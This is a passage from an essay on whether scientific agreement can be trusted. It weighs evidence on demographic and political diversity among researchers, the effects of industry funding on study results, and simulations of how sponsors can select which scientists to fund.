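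The better argument for demographic variety is that we may not know in advance which differences will matter. Kim repeats Page's story that Google, after buying YouTube, found that 10% of uploaded videos were upside down. A left-handed person who heard about this pointed out that left-handed people tip their phones the other way. An engineer could have discovered this by watching left-handed people film, but would have had no reason to do so without already suspecting that handedness mattered.

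Something similar happened in the study of apes and monkeys. Early primatologists were mostly men, and they concentrated on aggression in male-dominated species. Women who joined the field paid more attention to females and studied other species, and they found a much wider range of social arrangements. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, accept that admitting women improved primatology. Women in general had the missing perspective, so almost any increase in their number was likely to supply it.

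In practice, a field will probably not notice some of its assumptions without people from a different background. But the stories that support this come from cases in which variety helped, and people don't tell stories about the cases in which it added nothing. The stories show that demographic diversity can expose a hidden assumption, but an outsider also needs to know how often it does so, and on which subjects.

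### Do people think harder in mixed company?

Demographic diversity might also help even when it isn't a proxy for anything else if, as Jeong mentions, people explain and criticise more in mixed groups. They may do so simply because they expect people who look different to disagree with them. Steel and colleagues describe this as an improvement in information elaboration, in which group members share, combine and discuss what they know. They add that people are more eager to agree with others like themselves, so members of a uniform group may not voice their doubts.

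Several experiments support this idea. *Hidden figures* (Peters 2021) reports a study of mock juries in which white jurors raised more new facts about the case and made fewer errors when the jury was racially mixed. In another experiment, people who expected to join a mixed group prepared more thoroughly than those who expected a uniform one.

The social difference between team members need not be related to the task. Researchers put students into teams of three to choose which company another company should buy, and told them which side of campus their teammates lived on. Many students expected people from their own side to agree with them. When a member of the majority disagreed with the others, students whose teammates all came from their own side of campus disliked the disagreement more and put less effort into the task than students in mixed teams.

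If this is right, demographic traits are not special in making people think harder, since living on the other side of campus seems to work too. The effect also depends on people knowing that they are in mixed company. Members of a panel that meets to write a report are likely to know this, but much of a field's agreement forms among people who read one another's papers and may know nothing about who wrote them. And if mixed company made people reason much better in ordinary workplaces, one might expect Wallrich and colleagues to have found a correlation larger than 0.014, unless the drawbacks of diversity cancel most of the gain.

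In a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues found that members of demographically diverse teams do more social categorisation, sorting one another into "us" and "them". Steel and colleagues add that some of the extra scrutiny in diverse teams may come from prejudice, if people check a colleague's claims more carefully because they trust her less.

Peters doubts that prejudice is much help. In studies of 97 teams, sharing information made teams do worse when their members were wrong about who was competent, because they gave the most weight to the wrong people. Peters therefore distinguishes between knowing only that a group is mixed and also knowing who belongs to which category. He argues that in a competitive or strongly divided setting, knowing who belongs to which category is likely to produce distrust and make people ignore useful contributions. Knowing only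 that the group is mixed should still make everyone expect disagreement.

His best evidence is an experiment in which people traded imaginary property online. They knew whether their market was ethnically mixed but could not tell who had made which offer. Prices in the mixed markets matched true values 58% better than prices in the uniform ones.

Peters thinks many scientific groups are competitive and divided enough for this to matter. In one survey, 449 earth scientists rated social scientists as significantly less competent than natural scientists. He suggests that a research group's organisers could tell members that they differ in, say, religion, sexuality and politics, without telling them who is what. This would not work for visible traits, and Peters accepts that there may be better reasons for openness. He also admits that nobody has tested the idea on the kind of scientific group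 he has in mind. Outsiders, at least, could judge how mixed a panel is from overall figures without knowing any member's religion.

### Learning what outsiders know

Collins and colleagues support demographic diversity as a matter of justice but think it only sometimes improves knowledge. In most cases, they argue, scientists should instead learn to understand the people whose experience they lack. They call the result virtual diversity.

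Collins and colleagues' argument depends on a distinction between contributory expertise, which is the ability to do something, such as farm sheep or play football, and interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss it fluently and judge it soundly. A person can have interactional expertise without being able to do the thing itself, as a sports coach may. People gain it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins and colleagues propose to test for it with an imitation game, in which a scientist who has learned from farmers would try to pass as a farmer when questioned by a real one.

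Equal access to scientific careers may still leave relevant knowledge out of a group of experts, mainly for a statistical reason. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in the north of England, and scientists ignored what local sheep farmers knew about their animals and hills. Even if Britain had been a perfectly equal society, with sheep farmers' children as likely as anyone else's to become scientists, there are so few sheep farmers that the chance of finding one among the handful of experts on this contamination would have been close to zero. Scientists would still have needed to go and talk to the farmers.

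The same is true of rare illnesses. Having more female gynaecologists makes it more likely that a patient's doctor has had a common problem herself. But hardly any doctor will have had a molar pregnancy, a rare condition in which abnormal tissue grows in place of a normal pregnancy. Doctors learn about it mostly by talking to patients and other doctors.

Collins and colleagues also argue that injustice does not always damage knowledge. According to the usual story, which some historians dispute, Crick and Watson used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work on DNA without properly crediting her. If so, they wronged her, but their account of the double helix was no less accurate, because they had recognised how good her work was.

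Virtual diversity takes time, money and hosts willing to have a scientist around. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers may have a few superficial conversations and then claim to speak for a community, and that Indigenous people in particular may see this as another form of colonial rule. An outsider will find it hard to tell a thorough effort from a superficial one. A list of authors may show that a panel on sheep farming includes no farmers, but not how long its members spent with farmers.

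Their statistical argument is convincing for specialised experience, which demographic change will rarely supply. But virtual diversity gives scientists more information without changing their interests. A toxicologist who spends a year among farmworkers may learn how they actually handle a herbicide, and this may correct a mistake about how much of it they breathe in. If the herbicide's manufacturer pays her salary, however, her financial interest remains the same. Virtual diversity therefore does little about bias that comes from money or from scientists' wish to protect their own field.

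Shared assumptions can also affect whose experience scientists think is worth learning about. The scientists in Cumbria could have talked to the farmers, but did not think the farmers had much to teach them. Male primatologists could have asked female colleagues what they were overlooking, but only if they already suspected they were overlooking something. Women who joined the field could study female apes without waiting for the men to take an interest in the subject.

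## Does a shared political outlook distort what scientists agree on?

A scientific panel can include men and women of many ages and nationalities who nearly all vote the same way. If they agree about the effects of immigration or the causes of inequality, an outsider may wonder whether the evidence persuaded them or the conclusion suited their politics.

### How far left are academics?

Most figures on academics' politics come from the United States. *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi, 2026) reviews 24 studies of American academics from 2012 to 2025. Sixteen were surveys, and the rest used voter registration, political donations or social media. Left-leaning academics outnumbered right-leaning ones in every study except a survey that Florida's legislature ordered and the academics' union told its members to ignore.

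Estimates of the ratio of left to right range from 2 to 1 up to 82 to 1, depending heavily on the method. The most rigorous and comprehensive studies tend to find the smallest imbalance. These ratios also leave out everyone in the middle.

Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, identified academics' politics from voter files instead of asking them. They took names from the salary records of 33 leading state universities and searched for them in the files, starting with nearby counties. In nine states without party registration, they used the party primaries in which people had voted. At the average university, 18% of academics belonged to neither major party and 29% were not registered to vote, partly because some were foreign.

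| Academics | Method | Left or Democratic | Right or Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time teachers at US four-year colleges, 2016–17 | Survey, weighted to match the profession | 60% | 12% |
| 33 US state universities, 2017–23 | Voter records | 41% | 12% |
| Harvard arts and sciences, 2025 | Student newspaper's survey | 63% | 10% |
| Yale, 2025 | Voter and donation records | 66% | 1.8% |
| Social psychologists, 2012 | Email survey | 85% | 6% |

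Political leanings also differ by field. In spring 2025 the Cohen Center for Modern Jewish Studies at Brandeis University surveyed more than 2,200 academics at 146 research universities. Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi report that 83% of those in the humanities leaned left, compared with 68% in the social sciences and 63% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In Baum and colleagues' voter records, the Democratic share ranged from 35% to 63% across fields. People who share a political label may still disagree, and the Cohen Center found a wide range of views on specific political issues.

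Donations give a more extreme picture. According to Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left' Than Bernie* (2026), one study found that the spread of views among the middle half of professors who donate has almost disappeared. Donors are an unusual group, though. Baum and colleagues found that 40% of Democratic academics had donated to campaigns, compared with 27% of Republican academics. Even the Republicans' donations were slightly to the left of the nation.

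There is much less evidence from other countries. In 2020 the sociologist Herman van de Werfhorst compared occupations across Europe and found that professors were further left than other professionals but no more alike in their politics. Michal Bilewicz and colleagues compared social psychologists in Western countries with those in post-communist Eastern Europe, and concluded that the usual complaint about liberal bias is too centred on America.

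### The case against a one-sided social psychology

In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), Duarte, Crawford and four colleagues make the best-known argument that this imbalance harms science. None of the six identifies as conservative. They think many, perhaps most, areas of social psychology are safe, and worry mainly about research on subjects that matter to the left, such as race, gender and inequality, and on conservatives themselves.

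Political values can enter research through the questions on a questionnaire. One team studying why people deny "environmental realities" measured denial partly by asking whether natural resources are plentiful enough if people work out how to use them. Duarte and colleagues object that this is a vague opinion that no data could refute, so people who agree with it are not denying a fact. They suggest that a better test would be to show people a film of the sea rising over an island and ask whether the sea was rising. They also recommend imagining the reverse case, in which a conservative field publishes papers on "the denial of the benefits of church attendance".

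Shared politics can also keep scientists from asking a question. Social psychologists had long described stereotypes as inaccurate without checking whether they were. In the 1970s Clark McCauley, one of the field's few conservatives, compared some stereotypes with population figures. Duarte and colleagues say that dozens of later studies have found stereotypes to be surprisingly accurate. The psychologist Alice Eagly replied that Duarte and colleagues misrepresent what the field believed.

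Their most convincing example concerns hypocrisy. Bob Altemeyer found that people with strongly authoritarian right-wing attitudes favoured compulsory Christian prayer in American schools over compulsory Muslim prayer in Arab ones. People without those attitudes opposed both, and Altemeyer concluded that they were more consistent. But people who value individual freedom have a reason to oppose any compulsory prayer. When Jarret Crawford asked about voluntary prayer instead, the authoritarians still favoured Christians, and the others now favoured Muslims.

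Crawford, one of Duarte's co-authors, describes himself as a liberal. His study shows that researchers in a politically uniform field can mistake a narrow test for a general truth, and that someone in the majority can correct the mistake. Duarte and colleagues accept this, but think researchers would correct such mistakes sooner if more of them had a motive to look.

Jussim (2023), another of the co-authors, guesses that scepticism on political topics starts to fail when the left outnumbers the right by about 3 to 1, but stresses that he has no data for this. A simple calculation suggests there may be no sharp threshold. If a journal picked three reviewers at random from a field that was 6% conservative, at least one would be conservative 17% of the time. The figure would be 39% if the field were 15% conservative, and 58% if it were 25% conservative.

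### What the critics replied

The journal published 33 commentaries alongside the article. Crawford (2015), in *Political diversity in social psychology*, reports that none of them disputed that uniform politics can in principle distort a field's conclusions. They disagreed mostly about whether recruiting more conservatives would help.

Andrew Gelman and Neil Gross had seen no evidence that social sciences generally produce better research when their researchers are politically mixed. This is a serious gap in the argument for political diversity, and Duarte and colleagues did not fill it. They relied largely on studies of small groups and on examples, and a few striking examples cannot show how often a field goes wrong.

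Others doubted that opposing biases cancel. Peter Ditto and colleagues argued that liberals and conservatives are both biased, and that more sophisticated thinkers are often more so. They expected that adding conservatives would broaden the questions psychologists ask but would not bring the field to the truth any faster. Hans-Rüdiger Pfister and Gisela Böhm thought that balancing political camps might bring political interests into science. Balancing the number of people in each camp also does not ensure that their errors cancel.

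Better methods might catch the errors without changing who does the research. Thomas Kessler and colleagues recommended testing theories across a systematic range of situations, and varying the kind of prayer is a small example. Joshua Tybur and Carlos Navarrete pointed out that evolutionary psychologists are as liberal as social psychologists, yet critics often accuse them of a conservative agenda. A theory that makes definite predictions can apparently lead people to conclusions they would not have chosen.

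Another common reply is that conservatives choose other careers. Duarte and colleagues agree that this explains part of the imbalance, since liberal students are more interested in doing doctorates. Baum and colleagues found similar sorting at one university, where students who arrived as liberals took more courses from Democratic teachers. Duarte and colleagues think discrimination also contributes. In the 2012 survey of social psychologists, 82% of liberals admitted they would be at least slightly inclined to choose the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates.

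If universities have few conservatives because few choose to apply, the complaint that universities treat them unfairly is weaker, but scholars' agreement is not much more trustworthy. A blind spot shared by everyone in a field affects their conclusions in the same way whether the people without it were rejected or never applied.

Scientists' politics may sometimes follow from the evidence. A climate scientist might support a party because it accepts what she already knows about the climate. Her party would then not explain her scientific views, and judging her colleagues by how they vote would overstate their bias.

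### Do researchers judge results by their politics?

The most direct experiments change a result or an author's name and keep everything else the same. In a 1975 study by Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript that reported left-wing student activists to be either mentally healthier or less healthy than other students, depending on the version. The more liberal reviewers rated the manuscript higher, and its statistics more adequate, when it reported that the activists were healthier. The less liberal reviewers showed no such preference, but none of them was known to be conservative.

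Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe a recent Norwegian experiment with a similar outcome. Researchers there rated the same study design higher when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

Economists are also less impartial than they think. In *Who Said or What Said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked economists how much they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the name attached to each statement. The economists agreed less when a statement was attributed to a less mainstream source with a different ideology, though 82% said only the content should matter. They also agreed less when no name was attached, so part of the effect is deference to famous people.

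These experiments are good evidence that politics can affect how scientists judge a paper. They do not show how often this changes what a field concludes, because a paper that one journal rejects may appear in another.

### The dispute over the immigration teams

Borjas and Breznau studied an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same survey data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration.

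The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Support for welfare fell by a statistically significant amount in 11.9% of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. Most estimates from both sides showed no significant effect. The average estimates were also close, at −0.019 for anti-immigration teams and 0.014 for pro-immigration teams.

The gap grew to 0.085, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates, once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience, statistical skill and academic disciplines. Five choices explained about two-thirds of the gap, including which countries to study and whether to count all foreign-born residents or only each year's arrivals. Other participants, who did not know whose plans they were reading, rated the designs of teams with strong views on either side lower than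 those of moderate teams.

The original project had found that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau think it missed an effect of politics because it adjusted for each team's choice of method. If politics affects results through those choices, adjusting for them hides the effect. The reasoning is sound, but it does not settle whether politics affected the results.

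Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, say there was no such bias. The adjustment for disciplines gave each combination of disciplines its own baseline. Four teams were each the only one with their combination, so their baselines absorbed their 80 results, which went against the theory, and these results had no effect on the estimate. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected what they call a coding error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes their finding that the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of 84 versions of the analysis.

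Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. In their original paper, they ran 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser standard of significance. So two pairs of researchers analysed the same dataset in hundreds of ways and reached opposite conclusions, much as the immigration teams did.

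The critics have the better case. The raw difference is small, and the result is too fragile to rely on because it depends on how four teams are grouped. But with only nine anti-immigration teams, a real effect could easily go undetected. A reader of the blog post also points out that the political labels are doubtful, since some libertarians favour immigration in the hope that it will reduce support for welfare.

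Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, the imbalance would have changed the overall result only a little. With 20 teams on each side instead of 31 and 9, the average across all 71 teams would have been about 0.013 lower on their adjusted figures, roughly a tenth of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A reader who relied on a single team would have had more reason to worry.

Economists' political leanings also show in their writing. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) trained a program to predict these leanings from the phrases in economists' papers, and found that the predictions correlated with the economists' estimates of quantities that matter for policy. The study covers real publications, but it cannot show whether the economists' politics influenced their estimates or the reverse.

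### Do politically slanted findings fail more often?

If liberal psychologists let weak studies through when they like the conclusions, those studies should fail more often when other researchers repeat them. Diego Reinero and colleagues tested this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (2020). They took 194 psychology articles that others had already tried to replicate, using more than 1.3 million participants in total. Doctoral students and members of the public from across the political spectrum rated how liberal or conservative each article's findings were.

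Liberal findings were no less likely to replicate than others. The team had chosen its analysis in advance, and Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results* describes how the team brought together rivals who expected different answers. The result is more convincing because one of them, Crawford, had co-written the original complaint about the field and had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

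PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability* notes that the articles were not a representative sample. A larger limitation is that replication can detect flukes and careless statistics but not loaded questions. Another team that gave people the "denial" questionnaire would probably get the same answers and could draw the same mistaken conclusion. Altemeyer's result on compulsory prayer might also replicate. Reinero and colleagues therefore have good evidence against one of Duarte's worries, that the field is too lenient with liberal findings, but almost none about the embedded assumptions.

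### What people do not say

Agreement is also weaker evidence if people who disagree keep quiet. In 2024 FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, surveyed academics at 55 universities. According to the Washington Examiner's *College faculty survey reveals conservatives not seen as 'positive fit'*, 55% of conservatives said they had hidden their political views to keep their jobs, compared with 17% of liberals. Among all respondents, 39% thought a conservative would be a poor fit in their department, and 3% thought a liberal would be.

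These figures concern political opinions, which an academic can hide without hiding any research. In a more relevant study, Cory Clark and colleagues (2024) asked 470 American psychology professors about ten controversial conclusions. For each conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Those who were more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. Someone who counted only public statements would therefore think psychologists were more united against these conclusions than they are.

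Some of this silence may come from academics misjudging their colleagues' views. In a 2026 survey by Heterodox Academy, the campaign group that published Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi's review, 62% of left-leaning academics and 46% of right-leaning ones valued political diversity in their field. On average, academics thought their typical colleague valued it less than they did. An anonymous poll of a field's members would be a cheap way to find out whether they privately hold the views they agree on in public.

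### Does this apply outside political subjects?

These findings don't generalize to all of science. Liberals have no special reason to want stomach acid to cause ulcers, for example, so an all-liberal profession could be trusted on this question as much as a politically mixed one.

For a political preference to affect results, researchers also need room to act on it. The immigration teams could defend many different combinations of countries, years, measures and statistical models. A chemist measuring a boiling point has far fewer choices, and colleagues can quickly repeat the work. Climate science and vaccine research are politically charged, but much of their evidence comes from measurements that people with different politics can check. The risk of distortion is greatest when a question has clear political stakes and the answer depends heavily on how researchers define and measure things.

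Even then, the relevant divide may not be between left and right. Economists who all vote for one party may disagree about free trade, and party labels in a survey may be a poor guide to how people divide over a newer subject such as AI risk.

### Does diversity require racist scientists?

If a missing outlook can hide a mistake, science may need to include every outlook. Under Longino's norms, a scientific community should hear its critics and respond to them, and she writes that it should cultivate dissenting voices as well as tolerate them. Many readers have taken this as an argument for including women and minorities. But the same reasoning apparently implies that a community with no racists should recruit some, since it too lacks a perspective.

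In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, the philosopher D. Hicks calls this the problem of pernicious diversity. Hicks first raised it in 2011 with the example of Nazi race scientists, and now applies it to hereditarianism, the attempt to explain racial inequalities by innate biological differences. Hicks says that explaining the inequalities this way also justifies them, though many hereditarians would deny that it does.

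The usual reply appeals to uptake, Longino's requirement that critics take account of the answers they receive. She used it against creationists. Several philosophers argue that racist scientists have likewise ignored strong objections, so a community can stop listening to those scientists without breaking its own norms.

Hicks thinks this is hard to establish. Each major objection to hereditarianism has a large technical literature, and a specialist would need a long time to decide who has answered whom. An outsider could not easily settle that, or the dispute over how each side treats the other's work. Hereditarians say that a taboo keeps them out of journals and that their opponents are the ones who ignore criticism. Hicks replies that mainstream journals have regularly published their work, but two hereditarians have answered that a taboo should be measured by how much controversy the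 work causes.

Kristina Rolin relies on a different norm, tempered equality of intellectual authority. She argues that racist and sexist ideologies take away people's authority because of who they are, so a community committed to equality need not tolerate them. Her argument works if equality means that members must treat one another as equals. In 2011 Hicks read the norm as giving everyone the same chance to take part and be judged on their work. On that reading, a racist has the same right to a hearing as anyone else. Hicks finds Longino's text ambiguous between the two readings.

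Rolin's reply gives a reason to exclude someone who dismisses Black colleagues' arguments because they are Black. Its implications are less clear for a researcher who treats every colleague with respect but defends a hereditarian hypothesis.

Hicks now argues that both the problem and the appeal to uptake focus too much on knowledge. Nazi scientists are objectionable mainly because they are Nazis, and would be even if they answered every critic politely. Hicks would therefore marginalise racist and sexist research because it is incompatible with treating people as equals and causes harm. White supremacists have cited genetic research to justify violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022.

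By "marginalising", Hicks means that funders, journals and professional societies would demand a stronger case before supporting such work, not that they would ban it. The greater the foreseeable harm, the stronger the case would have to be. Hicks defends this with John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's liberty to prevent harm to others.

Richard Haier, a former editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered a serious defense of free inquiry when he argued that publishing controversial research exposes it to criticism, whereas suppressing it does not. Kathleen Okruhlik doubts that Mill would have forbidden anyone to investigate whether a claim is true, and recommends more research by people who expect the racist claim to be false. Kirstin Borgerson accepts that a theory like Longino's must let even bigots be heard.

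Other critics object that a community should stay neutral on contested moral questions. Hicks replies that neutrality is itself contested, since people disagree about when it matters more than equality, but admits that this kind of reply is not especially compelling. The reply does show that neutrality needs a defence, and a fairly good one is that a rule letting institutions exclude research on moral grounds will serve whoever controls them. Lysenko's supporters also claimed to be defending the right values when they drove out geneticists. Hicks sets aside the question of who should decide which values are right, which is the most important question for anyone worried about abuse.

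The argument for diversity does not require scientists to recruit racists. Under Goldman's rule, someone who would find a racial hierarchy in any data adds no evidence by reporting one. The same is true of someone who would deny a difference whatever the data showed, so the rule applies to both sides. A dogmatic critic may still point out a real flaw, and scientists can correct it without hiring the critic.

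Excluding a view on moral grounds, even if it is justified, makes scientific agreement less informative to outsiders. When journals hold one side of a question to a higher standard, the lack of published support for that side is a weaker sign that it is wrong. Readers then have to rely more on the evidence itself and less on how many scientists agree.

Opponents sometimes agree on the evidence while disagreeing about values. Hicks describes a 2023 report on genetics and social behaviour by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, who included both supporters and critics of such research. Some regarded the pursuit of knowledge as an absolute freedom, while others wanted to weigh it against welfare and justice. Yet all agreed that no current method allows valid genetic comparisons of racial or ethnic groups on complex social traits, and that scientists should not attempt such comparisons without a compelling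 justification. This agreement about methods is hard to attribute to politics, because the supporters of this research had a strong reason to say that the methods worked.

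## Do shared funders and institutions undermine agreement?

Scientists with different politics may still take money from the same company. In the tobacco thought experiment, one industry paid for every study, so the studies' agreement gave an outsider no reason to believe them. Real companies rarely fund every study, so researchers can compare company-funded studies with the rest.

### How much do sponsored studies differ?

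*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After allowing for industry ties, Barnes and Bero found that a review's quality, peer-review status, topic and date did not predict its conclusion. The odds of concluding that passive smoking was not harmful were 88.4 times as high for reviews whose authors had industry ties (95% interval 16 to 477).

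A news item, BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported this as "88 times more likely", which misreads an odds ratio. Of the reviewers with industry ties, 94% found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, so they were about seven times as likely to do so. In this case, money made scientists look more divided than they were. Someone who counted all the reviews would have found that 37% judged passive smoking harmless, and three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

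The gap is smaller in drug research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, so if half of the other studies reported this, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

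Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A reader who relied on the standard checks would have missed whatever caused the gap.

*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 studies of meat and health. Of the 63 with meat-industry funding, 75% reached favourable conclusions, compared with 10% of independently funded studies. DeSmog's *Industry-Linked Studies Disproportionately Advocate Meat Consumption* (2026) describes a 2025 review of trials on unprocessed red meat and heart disease, in which industry-linked studies were four times as likely to be favourable or neutral.

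Some of the gap in the larger meat review may come from the two sides funding different questions. A trade body might fund research on the nutrients in beef while a public agency funds research on beef and cancer, and both could get correct answers. The pattern is also not universal. Food Politics' *Industry-funded study of the week* (2020) reports an analysis of alcohol research that found no apparent link between funding and results, although the industry had paid for so few of the studies that the analysis could have missed a link.

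### Design, publication and the choice of question

A company might sponsor more favourable studies simply because it tests better drugs. To rule this out, the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For instance, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

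*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found across 509 published trials that a drug's average advantage was 49% larger when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this difference seems to come from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, so the published record could be misleading even if each trial was reported honestly. Oostrom's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that publishing every trial would shrink the difference by roughly 50% to 90%, depending on how many trials are assumed to be missing.

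Trial design mattered less in these comparisons. Differences in dose, length and patients explained almost none of the effect, though the estimate is imprecise and the data did not cover every trial feature. But Oostrom compared only trials that used the same rival drug, which held an important design choice fixed. When she dropped that restriction, she found that companies also tended to test their drugs against weaker rivals.

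Rival companies can partly correct one another. The sponsorship effect was largest, at 83%, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, whose sponsors often wanted opposite results. If trials paid for by Wyeth and by Prozac's maker agreed about which drug worked better, it would be hard to attribute that agreement to funding. Agreement between the companies that depression needs drug treatment would be less convincing, since both profit from that conclusion. Neither company has much reason to pay for a trial of exercise, and checking the existing trials can't detect bias caused by leaving exercise untested.

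### A company can choose whom to fund

A sponsor can also influence a field without changing what any scientist does. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection and illustrates it with a medical disaster.

In the 1970s many doctors hoped that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious, treating only high-risk patients and judging the drugs by how many patients died, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic and counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks.

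Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began stricter studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views as before he took the money. He kept his funding, published a great deal, and was asked to write textbooks and advise the US drug regulator. Researchers with no industry funding adopted the heartbeat measure too. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

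This history cannot show how much the funding mattered, because counting heartbeats was also quicker and cheaper and might have spread anyway. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which money cannot influence anyone's judgement.

Twenty simulated scientists choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but the scientists measure recovery differently, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. Each scientist uses whichever option seems better, runs between 50 and 100 trials a round, and learns from colleagues' results as well as their own.

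A company gives extra trials to every scientist whose method makes the drug's success rate look higher than a set threshold, such as 48%. Scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular scientist is

that scientist's trials ÷ all the trials in the field.

Suppose that all 20 scientists run 75 trials a round and five of them use a method that flatters the drug. A newcomer has a 25% chance of learning that method. If the company pays for 100 extra trials for each of the five, they run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials, and the chance rises to 44%. Once ten scientists use the method and receive the money, it is 70%. (These figures are an illustration, not results from the simulation.)

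In the simulations, even modest company funding made the field noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. Every scientist was honest and updated rationally on the data, so interviews would not have found anyone who had changed their mind for money.

### Do diverse methods help the sponsor?

Industrial selection needs a variety of methods, because if all the scientists measured recovery in the same way, the company would have no reason to favour any of them over the others. The more their methods varied, the more easily the company could find some that suited it. Diversity among scientists at the start can therefore help a sponsor produce a misleading consensus later.

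The company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how each scientist's method will turn out, which no real company does. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) models a company that has to learn this by funding scientists and seeing what they report. The company still disrupted the consensus, again more easily when methods varied more.

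Neither model shows that a uniform field is safer. In both, methods vary around one that is right on average, so removing the variety leaves everyone with a good method, whereas a real field may agree on a bad one. If every cardiologist in 1980 had counted heartbeats, a company would not have needed to select any of them. The simulated scientists also never criticise one another's methods, and Longino expects such criticism to be the main benefit of diversity.

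A regulator can limit what a sponsor gains from choosing among methods by requiring particular ones. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug approval rules protect research in this way, by reducing diversity. This works only if the regulator picks a good method. Drug companies held a conference on how the regulator should evaluate heartbeat drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker there argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive".

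To an outsider, the number of methods that now support a field's conclusion matters more than the number the field began with. It also matters whether those methods include some that the sponsor had no reason to fund.

### Employers, senior figures and national systems

Scientists can depend on an institution even if no company pays for their research. They need jobs, promotions and references, and the people who provide these may have views of their own.

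An employer's influence is the most direct. In Teimouri and colleagues' review, all 16 studies with an author affiliated with the meat industry reached favourable conclusions. Holman and Bruner quote three industry scientists who call suspicion of industry research "completely irrational", because researchers in government, industry and universities come from the same laboratories and had the same teachers. That is a fair defence of their competence, but shared training also makes agreement among researchers from the three sectors less convincing.

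Senior scientists can also discourage disagreement without intending to. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to life-science fields after 452 eminent researchers died prematurely. The dead researchers' collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

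Azoulay's team found that most of the eminent researchers who died early had not used their control of grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. The study is some of the best evidence of institutional dependence, because the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a field. It shows that a dominant figure affects who contributes and which ideas they use, but not that the earlier consensus was wrong.

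A national evaluation system can put pressure on every university at once. Italy's research evaluation agency grades academics' work, and according to *Evaluation of Research(ers) and its Threat to Epistemic Pluralisms* (2017), the grades have steered a large share of public university funding and helped decide which professors may teach on some doctoral courses. The paper argues that such evaluation threatens the variety of research approaches. If assessors prefer one school of thought, academics across the country have the same reason to join it.

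Research evaluation can also distort the signs of agreement that outsiders rely on. In 2019 Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich found that after Italy tied careers and funding to citation counts, Italian research began to receive an unusually large share of its citations from within the country. They attributed this to academics strategically citing themselves and one another. Anyone who took those citations as endorsements would have overestimated how widely other scientists accepted the work.

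### Does public money make scientists independent?

Public funding usually removes the most obvious reason to distrust a sponsored result, which is that the sponsor has a product to sell. A scientist who depends on a public agency therefore has less reason to prefer one answer about a drug. There are exceptions, such as a defence ministry that pays for research on the health effects of its own weapons tests.

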